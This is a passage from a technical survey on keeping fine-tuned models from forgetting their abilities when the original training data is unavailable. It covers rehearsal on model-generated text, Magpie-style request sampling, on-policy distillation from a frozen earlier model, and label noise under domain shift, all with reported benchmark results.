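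KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = E[log p₀(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)]

where E is the average over passages x that p₀ writes. Training cannot change the first term. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary loss for predicting text, computed on p₀'s passages. Adding this loss to the loss on the new data therefore penalises drift away from the old model.

The training corpus does not appear in the formula. If 10% of the corpus was Spanish but the model writes Spanish only 4% of the time, about 4% of the rehearsal passages will be Spanish, and they will contain any mistakes the model makes in Spanish. In the two-gap bound, the model now determines both the input gap and the label gap.

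For someone who only wants to keep the model as it is, passages the model writes itself may even work better than its real training data. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned OLMo-1B, whose corpus is public, on mathematics. They report that training on passages the model had written prevented forgetting better than training on a portion of the real corpus. This is probably because real text contains things the model never learned to predict, so training on it also changes the model.

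In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A KL penalty on passages the model had written itself almost eliminated forgetting on three multiple-choice tests. The same penalty worked equally well on text from another model's corpus. But ordinary training on that text, with the actual next token as the label, caused more forgetting than no rehearsal. The source of the text apparently mattered less than whether the old model labelled it.

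Rehearsal also needs a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it close to the limit of what it could store. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss.

### Self-synthesised rehearsal

Passages written from an empty start mostly resemble web pages, books and code, so they may contain few examples of a particular task. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, generate examples of the tasks themselves. Before the model learns a new task, their method builds a rehearsal set for the previous one:

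1. Show the base model, the version before any of this fine-tuning, two examples of the old task. It continues the pattern with a new question and answer. Reordering the examples and sampling again gives more.
2. Discard the new answer and have the latest model, which has learned the old task, answer the question instead.
3. Group the results into 20 clusters by similarity, keep those nearest the cluster centres, and mix them into the training data for the new task.

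The base model writes the questions because fine-tuning on particular tasks weakens a model's ability to continue a pattern from examples. The base model's answers are unreliable, so the latest model acts as the labelling oracle and answers the questions instead.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7b on five tasks one after another, with 2,000 examples for each: answering questions, writing questions, judging sentiment, summarising and translating. The scores below measure overlap with reference answers, from 0 to 100, and the five-task figures are averages over three task orders. The third column shows how much the scores on earlier tasks had changed since the model learned them.

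| Rehearsal data | Average after 5 tasks | Change on earlier tasks | Average after 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.03 | −42.39 | 17.33 |
| 1% of the real examples | 49.67 | −4.02 | 60.64 |
| 10% of the real examples | 50.32 | −3.02 | 61.49 |
| Self-synthesised examples | 52.16 | −0.79 | 63.23 |
| (All tasks trained together) | 53.05 | | 64.69 |

With 200 examples per task, synthetic examples did better than real ones, seemingly because of their answers. When Huang and colleagues kept the real questions but replaced the reference answers with the latest model's, forgetting also decreased. Fully synthetic examples usually scored between these mixed examples and fully real ones. Leaving out step 2 made the results clearly worse. The clustering in step 3 mattered little, since a random selection could do just as well.

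The method still needs demonstrations, by default 1% of each old task's training data, or 20 examples. New examples can replace the originals. In one task order, new examples of the same tasks gave a score of 52.54, compared with 52.61 for the originals, and questions without answers also gave 52.61. A user could therefore write demonstrations by hand, but would have to know which tasks to write them for.

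Synthetic rehearsal is harder for a general assistant, which has no short list of tasks to rehearse. Huang and colleagues tried it on Alpaca-7b, which had been trained on 52,000 varied instructions, and used about 50 of those instructions as demonstrations. After training on five new tasks without rehearsal, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, fell from 21.08% to 8.82%. With synthetic rehearsal, it fell only to 19.68%. Synthetic rehearsal helped much less on MMLU, where the score fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without rehearsal and to 37.1% with it, but rehearsing real instructions did no better there.

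### Requests from an empty turn

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the need for demonstrations in *Magpie*. A chat model's developer surrounds each turn of a conversation with fixed markers, called the chat template, which separate the user's words from the model's. Xu and colleagues supply only the markers that open the user's turn. The model then continues the text, most likely with a request, such as a question about materials for building a nest. They give the model that request as an ordinary user turn and record its answer.

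Xu and colleagues collected 3 million request-answer pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 million from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for about $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand pairs respectively. It is a little surprising that the method works, because developers often train chat models to predict only the answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models retain an implicit memory of the requests, but they did not test this. Marek and colleagues doubted that chat models could write requests reliably, so they started from the marker that opens a text instead.

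*Magpie* filters whole request-answer pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rates each request for quality and difficulty, a separate reward model scores the answer, and a similarity search finds requests that repeat others. For their main set from the 70B model, Xu and colleagues kept requests of at least average quality, dropped repeats and the lowest-scoring answers, and then kept the 300,000 pairs with the longest answers.

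These filters select useful training data rather than a representative sample of the model's requests. A base Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on the filtered set won 25.08% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, compared with 21.65% for one fine-tuned on an unfiltered set of the same size. The official chat version, which had far more training data, won 22.92%. The filters also favour long answers, which probably makes the set less like the original instruction data.

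In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) use the same kind of prompting to prepare a rehearsal set. They draw 100,000 requests from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each write three answers to every request, and all three models score all nine answers on a five-point scale. The answer with the highest average score goes into the set. This filter keeps every request, including repeats.

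Ding and Wang then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general data. With their reconstructed set as the general data, the model averaged 39.21 on four general benchmarks, compared with 39.00 before fine-tuning. With eight public instruction sets instead, the averages ranged from 35.91 to 38.81.

Llama alone produced most of the benefit. When it wrote one answer per request, with no filter, the average was 38.81. Choosing the best of three of its own answers raised the average to 39.06. This single-model version is also closer to a true proxy set, because some of the labels in the full version come from GPT-4 and Qwen.

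### Whether the set resembles the original instructions

Ding and Wang claim that their set works because it mimics Llama's original instruction data. Their evidence is the benchmark scores and a chart of topics, which shows plenty of code, mathematics and reasoning. They couldn't compare the chart with Llama's real instruction data because that data is private.

The scores show that the model kept its abilities, but the rehearsal examples may not be the reason. The result tables include no run on medical data alone, so it is unclear how much the model would have forgotten without rehearsal. They also include no medical scores, so it is unclear how much the model learned. The public sets differed from the reconstructed one in both their requests and their answers.

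Shi and colleagues separated these two factors. They took 9,600 requests from a public collection, covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, and had each model answer them before fine-tuning. They then compared several kinds of rehearsal, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject:

| Rehearsal text | Labels | Average fall on five tests | Change on IFEval |
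|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| Passages from an empty start | Model's probabilities | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| Public requests with the collection's answers | The answers' own tokens | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| Public requests with the model's answers | The answers' own tokens | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| Public requests with the model's answers | Model's probabilities | 2.4 | −2.6 |

For the same requests, using the model's own answers more than halved the forgetting. The same public requests preserved most of the abilities of models from three families, though they could hardly have matched the private instruction data of all three. A reconstructed set could therefore maintain test scores without resembling the original requests at all, as long as the model wrote the answers. But the public requests were similar in kind to the tests, so the result may not extend to abilities that neither the requests nor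 the tests covered.

The second row also gives a reason for caution about the Verilog result. Rehearsal on passages generated from an empty prompt left a 14-point loss on IFEval, and the multiple-choice tests that Marek and colleagues used may not detect that kind of loss.

Checking directly whether generated examples resemble the real ones requires a model whose instruction data are public. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used OLMo 2, which has 939,000 instruction examples. They drew a million samples from the model by prompting it with the opening of the chat template. They then converted every sample and real example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the closest real example for each sample.

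Some samples were near copies of real examples. One arithmetic question had the same numbers and right answer as a real example, but different wrong options. Such near copies undermine Ding and Wang's claim that this kind of method cannot extract exact training data. In a smaller comparison, the average similarity to the closest real example was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 with only the marker that opens a text, where 1 is the maximum, so the template brings the samples closer to the instruction data.

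However, a million copies of one real question would get a perfect score on that measure. Barbero and colleagues therefore also reversed the search and looked for the closest sample to each real example. The model reproduced some examples much more closely than others, particularly those that resembled text from earlier stages of training or that occurred in many versions.

They also trained the untuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering with Gemini 2.5, and compared the result with the same model trained on the real instruction data.

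| Test | Real instruction data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

This is much stronger evidence than retained scores, because the untuned model had to learn to be an assistant from the data. It learned most of that behaviour from the extracted set, but fell 16 points short on following precise instructions, where Shi and colleagues also found the largest losses. Barbero and colleagues suspect that their samples contained too few examples of such instructions.

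They suggest that adding real examples would help. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built in roughly this way. Its developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, whose instruction data are public, and for rehearsal they used some of that data along with text Nemotron had written.

### Missing topics and repeated rounds

More than half the requests that *Magpie* drew from the 70B model were for information, and relatively few needed reasoning. Llama-3-8B scored 47.92% on GSM8K after training on the filtered set, while the official chat version scored 71.72%. Xu and colleagues then added 150,000 requests for mathematics, code and reasoning, which they obtained by first telling the model that it was a chatbot for that subject. This raised the score to 63.08%, but users can only correct a gap this way if they know about it.

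Rare topics are easy to miss by chance. If the model writes a kind of request once in 100,000 draws on average, a set of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Repeats make this worse because they use up draws. *Magpie*'s usual setting removes only requests that are identical under its similarity measure, so close paraphrases remain.

The losses can compound if the user fine-tunes again later and has the updated model write a new set of examples. Suppose a topic makes up 1% of what the model writes, each set has 200 examples, and each new model writes about topics in the same proportions as the last set. The topic then has a 13% chance of being missing from the first set, and it cannot return once it is missing. By the fifth set, the chance that it has disappeared is slightly over 50%. Real models should lose topics more slowly, since they also retain much of what they learned before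 the latest set.

Wrong answers can also accumulate, because each model inherits its predecessor's mistakes and may add its own. If 2% of the right answers became wrong in each round and none were corrected, about 90% of the answers that were right at the start would still be right after five rounds.

Small models may be especially prone to this. Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite worked solutions in their own words. The models could see the originals, but their rewritten answers averaged only 60% accuracy. To remedy this, the researchers had a slightly larger model from the same family do the rewriting and discarded any result whose final answer had changed. That check is often impossible for rehearsal examples because there is no correct answer to compare with.

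Self-synthesised rehearsal limits both kinds of loss by generating examples of each task once, just after the model has learned it, and reusing them in every later round. After ten tasks, scores on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 1.56 points, compared with 4.03 for rehearsal on 10% of the real examples.

Marek and colleagues taught a tiny model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it write a new set of examples of all the earlier tasks. By the last task, the copy writing the addition examples had itself rehearsed on generated examples, but the model had still forgotten nothing.

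That is encouraging, but these tasks are unusually easy to rehearse. Three-digit problems are so similar that a model can handle them without seeing every one. Each sample also began with a marker identifying its dataset, so a whole task was unlikely to be left out by chance. Requests to a chat assistant are far more varied and have no such markers. Marek and colleagues also warn that learning many tasks in sequence could cause new problems. For now, keeping the first rehearsal set and adding to it seems safer than replacing it, and storing the text costs very little.

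## Asking the frozen model for labels during new training

A rehearsal set takes work to build and may miss some of what the model could do. A user can instead have the frozen model label inputs that the new training already supplies, either the new task's examples or text the student generates as it trains. Nobody picks these inputs to represent the source data, so how well they cover it depends on chance.

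### Old labels for new pictures

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to add classes to an image network without its original training data. Suppose a network recognises the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a user wants it to recognise bird species too. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the original network on every bird photograph and record its probabilities for the 1,000 old classes.
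2. Add an output layer for the bird species, with random weights.
3. Train only that layer, leaving the rest of the network fixed.
4. Train the whole network. Each photograph now has two labels, the true species and the recorded probabilities.

The loss for one photograph is

L = L_new + λ L_old + R

L_new = −log (probability of the true species),  L_old = −Σᵢ y′ᵢ log ŷ′ᵢ

Here y′ is the recorded distribution over the old classes and ŷ′ is the current network's, both at a temperature of 2. R is a small penalty on large weights, and λ, usually 1, sets how much the old task counts. L_old equals the KL divergence between the two distributions plus a constant, so it is lowest when the network's output for the photograph exactly matches the recorded one, as it does when step 4 begins. L_old affects training only after the bird task has changed the weights that both tasks share.

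The table shows accuracy on the old task before and after the network learns the new one. The first four rows are for AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and the last is for VGG, a deeper network. VOC contains photographs of 20 kinds of common objects, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

| Old task | New task | Original network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recorded labels | Real old data |
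|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VOC objects | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| ImageNet | Birds | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Places365 | Birds | 51.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet | Handwritten digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet (VGG) | Birds | 68.8% | 50.7% | 60.6% | 68.6% |

In all five cases, the network performed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on the new task. Recorded labels prevented more than half of the forgetting in four cases, but only about a quarter in the digits case.

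The digits are the clearest example of a poor substitute for the old inputs. When Li and Hoiem mixed in real ImageNet photographs, the network lost almost no performance, so it had enough capacity for both tasks. The recorded labels were also exactly what the old network produced. That leaves the difference between the digits and the old inputs as the explanation. White strokes on a black background presumably reveal very little about how the network distinguishes a husky from a poodle, so its responses to dogs can change while its responses to digits stay the same. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise says the method should help when the old and new tasks are similar.

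In the VGG row, recorded labels still left an eight-point loss that the real data would have avoided, even though ImageNet includes birds. VGG was the better network, so it had more accuracy to lose, and bird photographs alone could not preserve all of it.

Li and Hoiem also tried penalising changes to the weights instead of the outputs. This worked less well, and they think the reason is that many small changes to weights can add up to a large change in outputs. When they added several tasks in turn, they recorded new labels from the latest network each time, and performance on the old task gradually fell behind that of joint training on real data. A-LTM was a nearly identical method from the same period, but its developers concluded that the original data were necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to A-LTM's use of small old datasets and large new ones. Someone who starts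 from a large released model is closer to Li and Hoiem's situation, unless the new dataset is also very large.

### A frozen snapshot against hallucination

The same loss works on language models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used it to stop a model from giving wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly, which is what they mean by hallucination. (Hoiem is one of the co-authors.)

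Qwen 2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained no new facts.

To reduce the fall, they first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, to teach it the question-and-answer format, and froze a copy. They then trained on all 16,000 facts while penalising the KL divergence from the frozen copy at every token. The fall shrank to about 2 points. The model also learned nearly as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points), which is a little surprising. The frozen copy gives the right answer to a new question a low probability, so the KL penalty works against learning that answer.

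None of the test facts appeared in training, so the method must have protected inputs that the frozen copy never labelled. A second experiment, in which Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places, suggests how. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. Learning the name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by 10.3 points, and learning the codes lowered it by 2.1. Two other kinds of name caused drops between these, and the drop was larger for the kind whose internal representations in the model more closely resembled those of real cities. With a million invented places, the name-like ones lowered the score by 39 points and the codes by at most 4.

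So the old facts the model forgot were mostly ones that resembled the new facts, and the new examples are a reasonable proxy for those. That may be why the method worked much better here than with digits and ImageNet, where the model also got worse on photographs that looked nothing like the new inputs.

The result also held on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with the frozen copy. A simpler method, training only the model's attention layers, limited the fall to 0.9 points but improved instruction-following less. In the first experiment, the model also learned almost no new facts with this method, so it suits users who only want to change the model's behaviour.

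### Scoring the student's own text

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a response to a prompt and the frozen model scores every token. ("On-policy" is a reinforcement learning term for training on the current model's own behaviour.) The user supplies prompts but no answers.

Let p be the student and q the frozen model. The aim is to reduce

KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(y) − log q(y)]

where y is a response that the student writes and E is the average over such responses. The student comes first here, so this is the reverse of the divergence in ordinary distillation. It penalises the student for writing what the frozen model would not, whereas the usual direction penalises it for failing to write what the frozen model would.

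The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

KL(p ‖ q) = E[Σₜ (log p(yₜ | cₜ) − log q(yₜ | cₜ))]

Here yₜ is token t and cₜ is everything before it, including the prompt. Each term, averaged over the tokens that the student might write at that point, is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. A single sampled token gives an unbiased estimate of it. Reversing the sign gives the token's score:

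sₜ = log q(yₜ | cₜ) − log p(yₜ | cₜ)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the prompt asks for a greeting entirely in lowercase, but the student has partly forgotten how to follow such instructions and writes "Hi Anna".

| Token | Student's probability | Frozen model's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
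| "Anna" | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |

The first score makes "Hi" less likely next time. If the student had written "hi", the score would have been +1.50, because the student gives "hi" a probability of 0.20 and the frozen model gives it 0.90. The second score is positive, although the capital is wrong, because the frozen model predicts a capitalised name after "Hi". The penalty therefore falls mainly on the token where the response went wrong, and the scores can even reward later tokens that follow from that error.

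Real responses show the same pattern. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, gives the example of a small student model that treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

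The user needs only one number per token from the frozen model, which computes them all in a single pass. An interface that returns the probability of text the user supplies is enough, but one that only generates text is not. The two models must also split text into tokens in the same way. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tag that the student writes as three tokens but the teacher would split differently, so the teacher gives the student's tokens low probability even when the text is right. Using an earlier version of the same model as the teacher normally avoids this problem.

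### Restoring a model with its earlier version

Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. The lab started from Qwen3-8B, a chat model whose original training data it did not have. The table shows the model's scores on questions about the documents and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
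|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data were a rehearsal set like those in the previous section, with public prompts and Qwen3-8B's own answers. They prevented most of the damage, but no proportion of chat data kept the IFEval score at 85%. Thinking Machines Lab then had the damaged model answer the same public collection of prompts while the original Qwen3-8B scored each token. This recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval. The model's score for knowledge of the documents also rose by five points, although none of the prompts concerned them, so some of that knowledge was probably still in the model but hard to elicit.

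The published scores do not cover any attempt to restore the model trained only on documents, so on-policy distillation may be good at repairing moderate damage but unable to recover 40 points by itself.

*Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) applies the same remedy to a shopping search model whose general language abilities declined during training on e-commerce data. The developers could not replay the base model's proprietary corpus, so they used the base model to score the new model's responses to general prompts while continuing the e-commerce training. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to models damaged by compression or fine-tuning, with the undamaged version as the teacher.

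### Fixed samples and current ones

Generating the frozen model's answers once and training on them would be simpler. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a set of prompts, which should be the easiest case because there was nothing to learn. The model's IFEval score still fell at every practical learning rate.

The company's explanation is sampling error. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time, but a batch of ten of its answers contains eight yeses. Training on that batch pushes the model towards 80%. The next batch may push it back, but by then the model has changed, so the stored answers no longer quite match those it would give. These errors can build up over long responses.

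Scoring current outputs avoids this. While the student and the frozen model both give "yes" a probability of 70%, every "yes" scores log 0.7 − log 0.7 = 0, regardless of which answers are sampled. If the student drifts to 80%, "yes" scores −0.13 and "no" scores +0.41, and both scores push the student back toward 70%.

However, the comparison changes both the text and the labels. Training with soft labels on fixed text would also not change a student that already matches the frozen model, because the loss is at its minimum when the two distributions agree. At least part of the harm must therefore come from treating sampled tokens as hard labels. This fits Marek and colleagues' earlier finding that a KL penalty on stored passages nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests.

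Labelling text the student currently writes also gives it guidance for the situations it actually reaches. The frozen model's own answers to the greeting prompt would nearly all begin with "hi", so they contain almost nothing about how to continue after "Hi". A student trained on those answers that still often starts with "Hi" gets little guidance for the rest of the response, and one early mistake can lead it further and further from anything it saw in training.

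Two studies of learning new tasks also suggest that training on text the current model generates causes less forgetting than training on stored text. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a model's own stored answers caused considerably more forgetting than reinforcement learning that improved performance on the new task by a similar amount. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the student learned less about programming and forgot more when fine-tuned on a teacher's stored answers than when distilled on its own attempts. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the text, since the training signals differed too.

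*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the text the teacher scores need not come from the current version of the student. The student wrote one response to each prompt before distillation began, the teacher scored those responses once, and the student trained on the stored scores. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 57.0% on three mathematics tests, compared with 55.6% when the teacher scored fresh text throughout and 50.8% before distillation. Training with stored scores took 30 GPU hours instead of 120.

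This works because the student changes only modestly during distillation, so text it wrote at the start still resembles what it would write later. Wu and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical updates at the start and that the possible difference grows as the student changes. They were teaching mathematics and programming, not repairing a damaged model, so whether one round of stored text is enough for repair remains untested. If it is, the stored responses and scores would serve as a proxy set that the user could keep using after losing access to the frozen model.

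### Which teachers work

A better model is not necessarily a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. One was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further training by reinforcement learning. With this teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The other teacher, R1-Distill-7B, was larger and slightly better at mathematics, but the student did not improve at all.

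Li and colleagues propose two conditions. First, the teacher and student should reason in compatible ways. The researchers measure this by the share of the student's most probable next tokens that are also among the teacher's. This overlap rose from 72% to over 91% in a successful run but stagnated in failing runs. Second, the teacher needs abilities that the student has not had the chance to learn. R1-Distill-7B came from the same training process as the student and apparently could teach it little that was new.

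An earlier version of the student should easily meet the first condition, and it meets the second for whatever the student has forgotten. But it lacks whatever the student has learned since. Li and colleagues showed this by reversing their experiment, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and the model it came from as the teacher. The student's accuracy in mathematics fell almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model had scored higher than the student.

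Thinking Machines Lab's assistant kept its new knowledge under a similar procedure, probably because its prompts were general chat unrelated to the documents. Li and colleagues, by contrast, tested the student on the subject where it had improved. This suggests querying the frozen model on prompts that exercise the old abilities, and either avoiding queries on the new task or continuing to train on that task at the same time, as the shopping model's developers did.

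Prompts that resemble the teacher's own training data work best. Rewording only the instructions around each mathematics problem to match the teacher's training format improved the student's results. Reusing problems from that training also helped but made the student's output less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other problems. Someone who has lost the source data seldom has the original prompts but may know their format.

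The teacher should also stay the same across training stages. Training often begins with fine-tuning on a teacher's answers and continues with on-policy distillation. Wu and colleagues tried every combination of Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B as teachers for the two stages. The table shows the student's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Teacher for fine-tuning | Teacher for distillation | Accuracy |
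|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | QwQ-32B | 64.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B | 65.0% |
| QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B | 66.5% |

Changing from Qwen3-32B to QwQ-32B between stages lowered performance by 3.7 points, and by 6.8 points with stored scores. This suggests that a user restoring an old model should also have the frozen model write the answers in any rehearsal set. Thinking Machines Lab did this with Qwen3-8B and found that the model's own answers preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

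### When the student's text goes wrong

On-policy distillation relies on the frozen model giving useful labels for text it would not have written. This can fail, as in the greeting example, where a token that continued a mistake got a positive score. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. The student trained only on problems it was currently failing, so most of its text contained errors. During training, its divergence from the teacher fell as intended, but so did its accuracy on other problems. Someone monitoring only the divergence would have thought the training was working.

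In another example, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* describes a student that got stuck repeating itself. The teacher also assigned a high probability to each repetition, given the ones before, so the scores barely penalised the loop.

Long responses make the labels less reliable. Li and colleagues cut off students' answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was right 37 percentage points more often than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. Training worked best with responses of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable towards the end with limits of 10,000 or more. This matters more for long reasoning and for agents that act over many steps than for restoring ordinary chat behaviour, where responses are short.

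### Using the method to teach new material

A frozen model cannot teach a fact it does not know, so some researchers put the right answer in the teacher's prompt but not in the student's. The teacher is the same model as the student, or a slowly updated copy, so training should change little else. Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Learning without Overwriting*, using a simplified model of reasoning as a path through a graph. When the teacher's prompt contains hints about the key steps, training changes only the probabilities at those steps, whereas fine-tuning on a complete solution changes probabilities along the whole path and can overwrite earlier tasks. The proof assumes that the model can already manage the easy steps and sometimes finds the hard ones.

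Results are less favourable when the material is unfamiliar. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared this kind of on-policy training with ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 48.0% before training, 41.4% after on-policy training and 70.5% after fine-tuning. On-policy training on the tool-use task left the model's average on five general tests unchanged at 65.98%, but its score on the task itself fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, so it kept its general abilities without learning the task.

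On-policy training can also forget more than fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B-Base started at 40.8% on IFEval. After training on the same task, it scored 17.1% with on-policy training and 33.1% with fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues got better results from fixed text, applying the teacher's soft labels to the dataset's correct answers instead of the student's attempts. Llama's average on the four tasks rose to 71.1%, and it forgot slightly less after training on tool use than with ordinary fine-tuning.

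*MIXSD* (2026) reports an even worse result for on-policy training. The study taught Qwen3 models invented facts and then averaged their scores on five general tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | On-policy | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.6% | 43.2% | 60.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 46.1% | 61.8% | 72.4% |

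On-policy training preserved more of the two larger models' abilities than fine-tuning did, but the smallest model lost almost all of its abilities. For the last column, the original model generated the training text. At each token, the new fact had a 50% chance of being in its context, so the text contained the fact but otherwise stayed close to what the model would have generated without it. The student then trained on that text with ordinary hard labels. With this method, the smallest model learned 97% of the facts and the 4-billion-parameter model learned 89%, compared with 99% and 100% for ordinary fine-tuning.

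## When the model's labels are systematically wrong

A frozen model's labelling mistakes cluster in regions of the input space, while human annotators' mistakes are mostly scattered. If ten people label similar pictures of trucks, perhaps two will write "car" and the other eight will outvote them. A model that mistakes that kind of truck for a car will label all ten pictures "car".

### Mistakes that no majority corrects

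Researchers usually assume that label noise is *bounded*, meaning that the right label is still the most likely one at every input. With two equally common classes, the chance of a wrong label then stays below one half everywhere. Yi and colleagues call the noise *unbounded* if that chance approaches 1 in some region, and they prove that domain shift can produce such regions.

Their proof extends the earlier example of the instrument that reads one unit too high from one dimension to d. The standard deviation σ is the same in every direction, and the shift moves both classes by the same vector Δ. If the class means were μ₁ and μ₂, the part of the shift that does harm is

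α = Δ · (μ₂ − μ₁) / ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖²

α is the movement along the line joining the two means, as a fraction of the distance between them. Movement parallel to the border takes no cases across it. In the instrument example, α was 0.5.

According to the theorem, a region exists where the source model mislabels at least a share 1 − δ of the cases whenever

α > log((1 − δ) / δ) / d

For δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 4.6 / d, so with 1,000 features, a shift of about half a percent of the distance between the classes is enough.

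The number of features matters because small amounts of evidence from each feature add up. The two classes used to be equally likely at the old border, but after the shift the log-odds there favour one of them by Δ · (μ₂ − μ₁) / σ². The theorem's conditions appear to assume that the class means differ by σ in each feature, which makes those log-odds equal to αd. If α is 0.01 and d is 1,000, the log-odds are 10, and the model is wrong more than 99.99% of the time just past the old border.

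But the theorem guarantees only that the region exists, and the region may contain almost no data. In the same model with 1,000 features, the class means are about 32 standard deviations apart, so a shift of one percent moves almost no cases across the border. Errors become common only as α approaches 0.5. At 0.45, about 6% of one class has crossed, and the model mislabels nearly every case just past the border. Real features are correlated and seldom normal, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

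Noise-robust losses, a common remedy for wrong labels, can fail when the noise is unbounded. Ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, grows without limit as p, the probability the student gives a label, approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect on training. Some noise-robust losses limit that effect. A student trained with such a loss can learn the right label when seven of ten nearly identical pictures have it, but it learns the wrong label when nine of the ten are mislabelled, as can happen under unbounded noise. Yi and colleagues prove that, for several of these losses, the best student for the noisy labels disagrees with the best student for the true labels almost everywhere in a region where the noise is unbounded.

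In tests by Yi and colleagues, three noise-robust losses beat ordinary cross-entropy but added little to existing adaptation methods. One of them, GJS, did worse than the researchers' preferred remedy, although it had earlier outperformed that remedy on datasets with real annotation mistakes. The researchers suspect that a model's labels under domain shift contain both bounded and unbounded noise, and that the robust losses deal only with the bounded part.

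### Relabelling by clusters and neighbours

A different approach is to correct the labels using the arrangement of the target data. The best-known example is SHOT, from 2020. Its relabelling step, as described by Diamant, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *De-Confusing Pseudo-Labels in Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, works as follows:

1. For each class, average the features of all the target images, weighting each image by the probability that the model gives that class. The result is the class's *centroid*.
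2. Give each image the label of its nearest centroid.
3. Train on the new labels and repeat the procedure every epoch.

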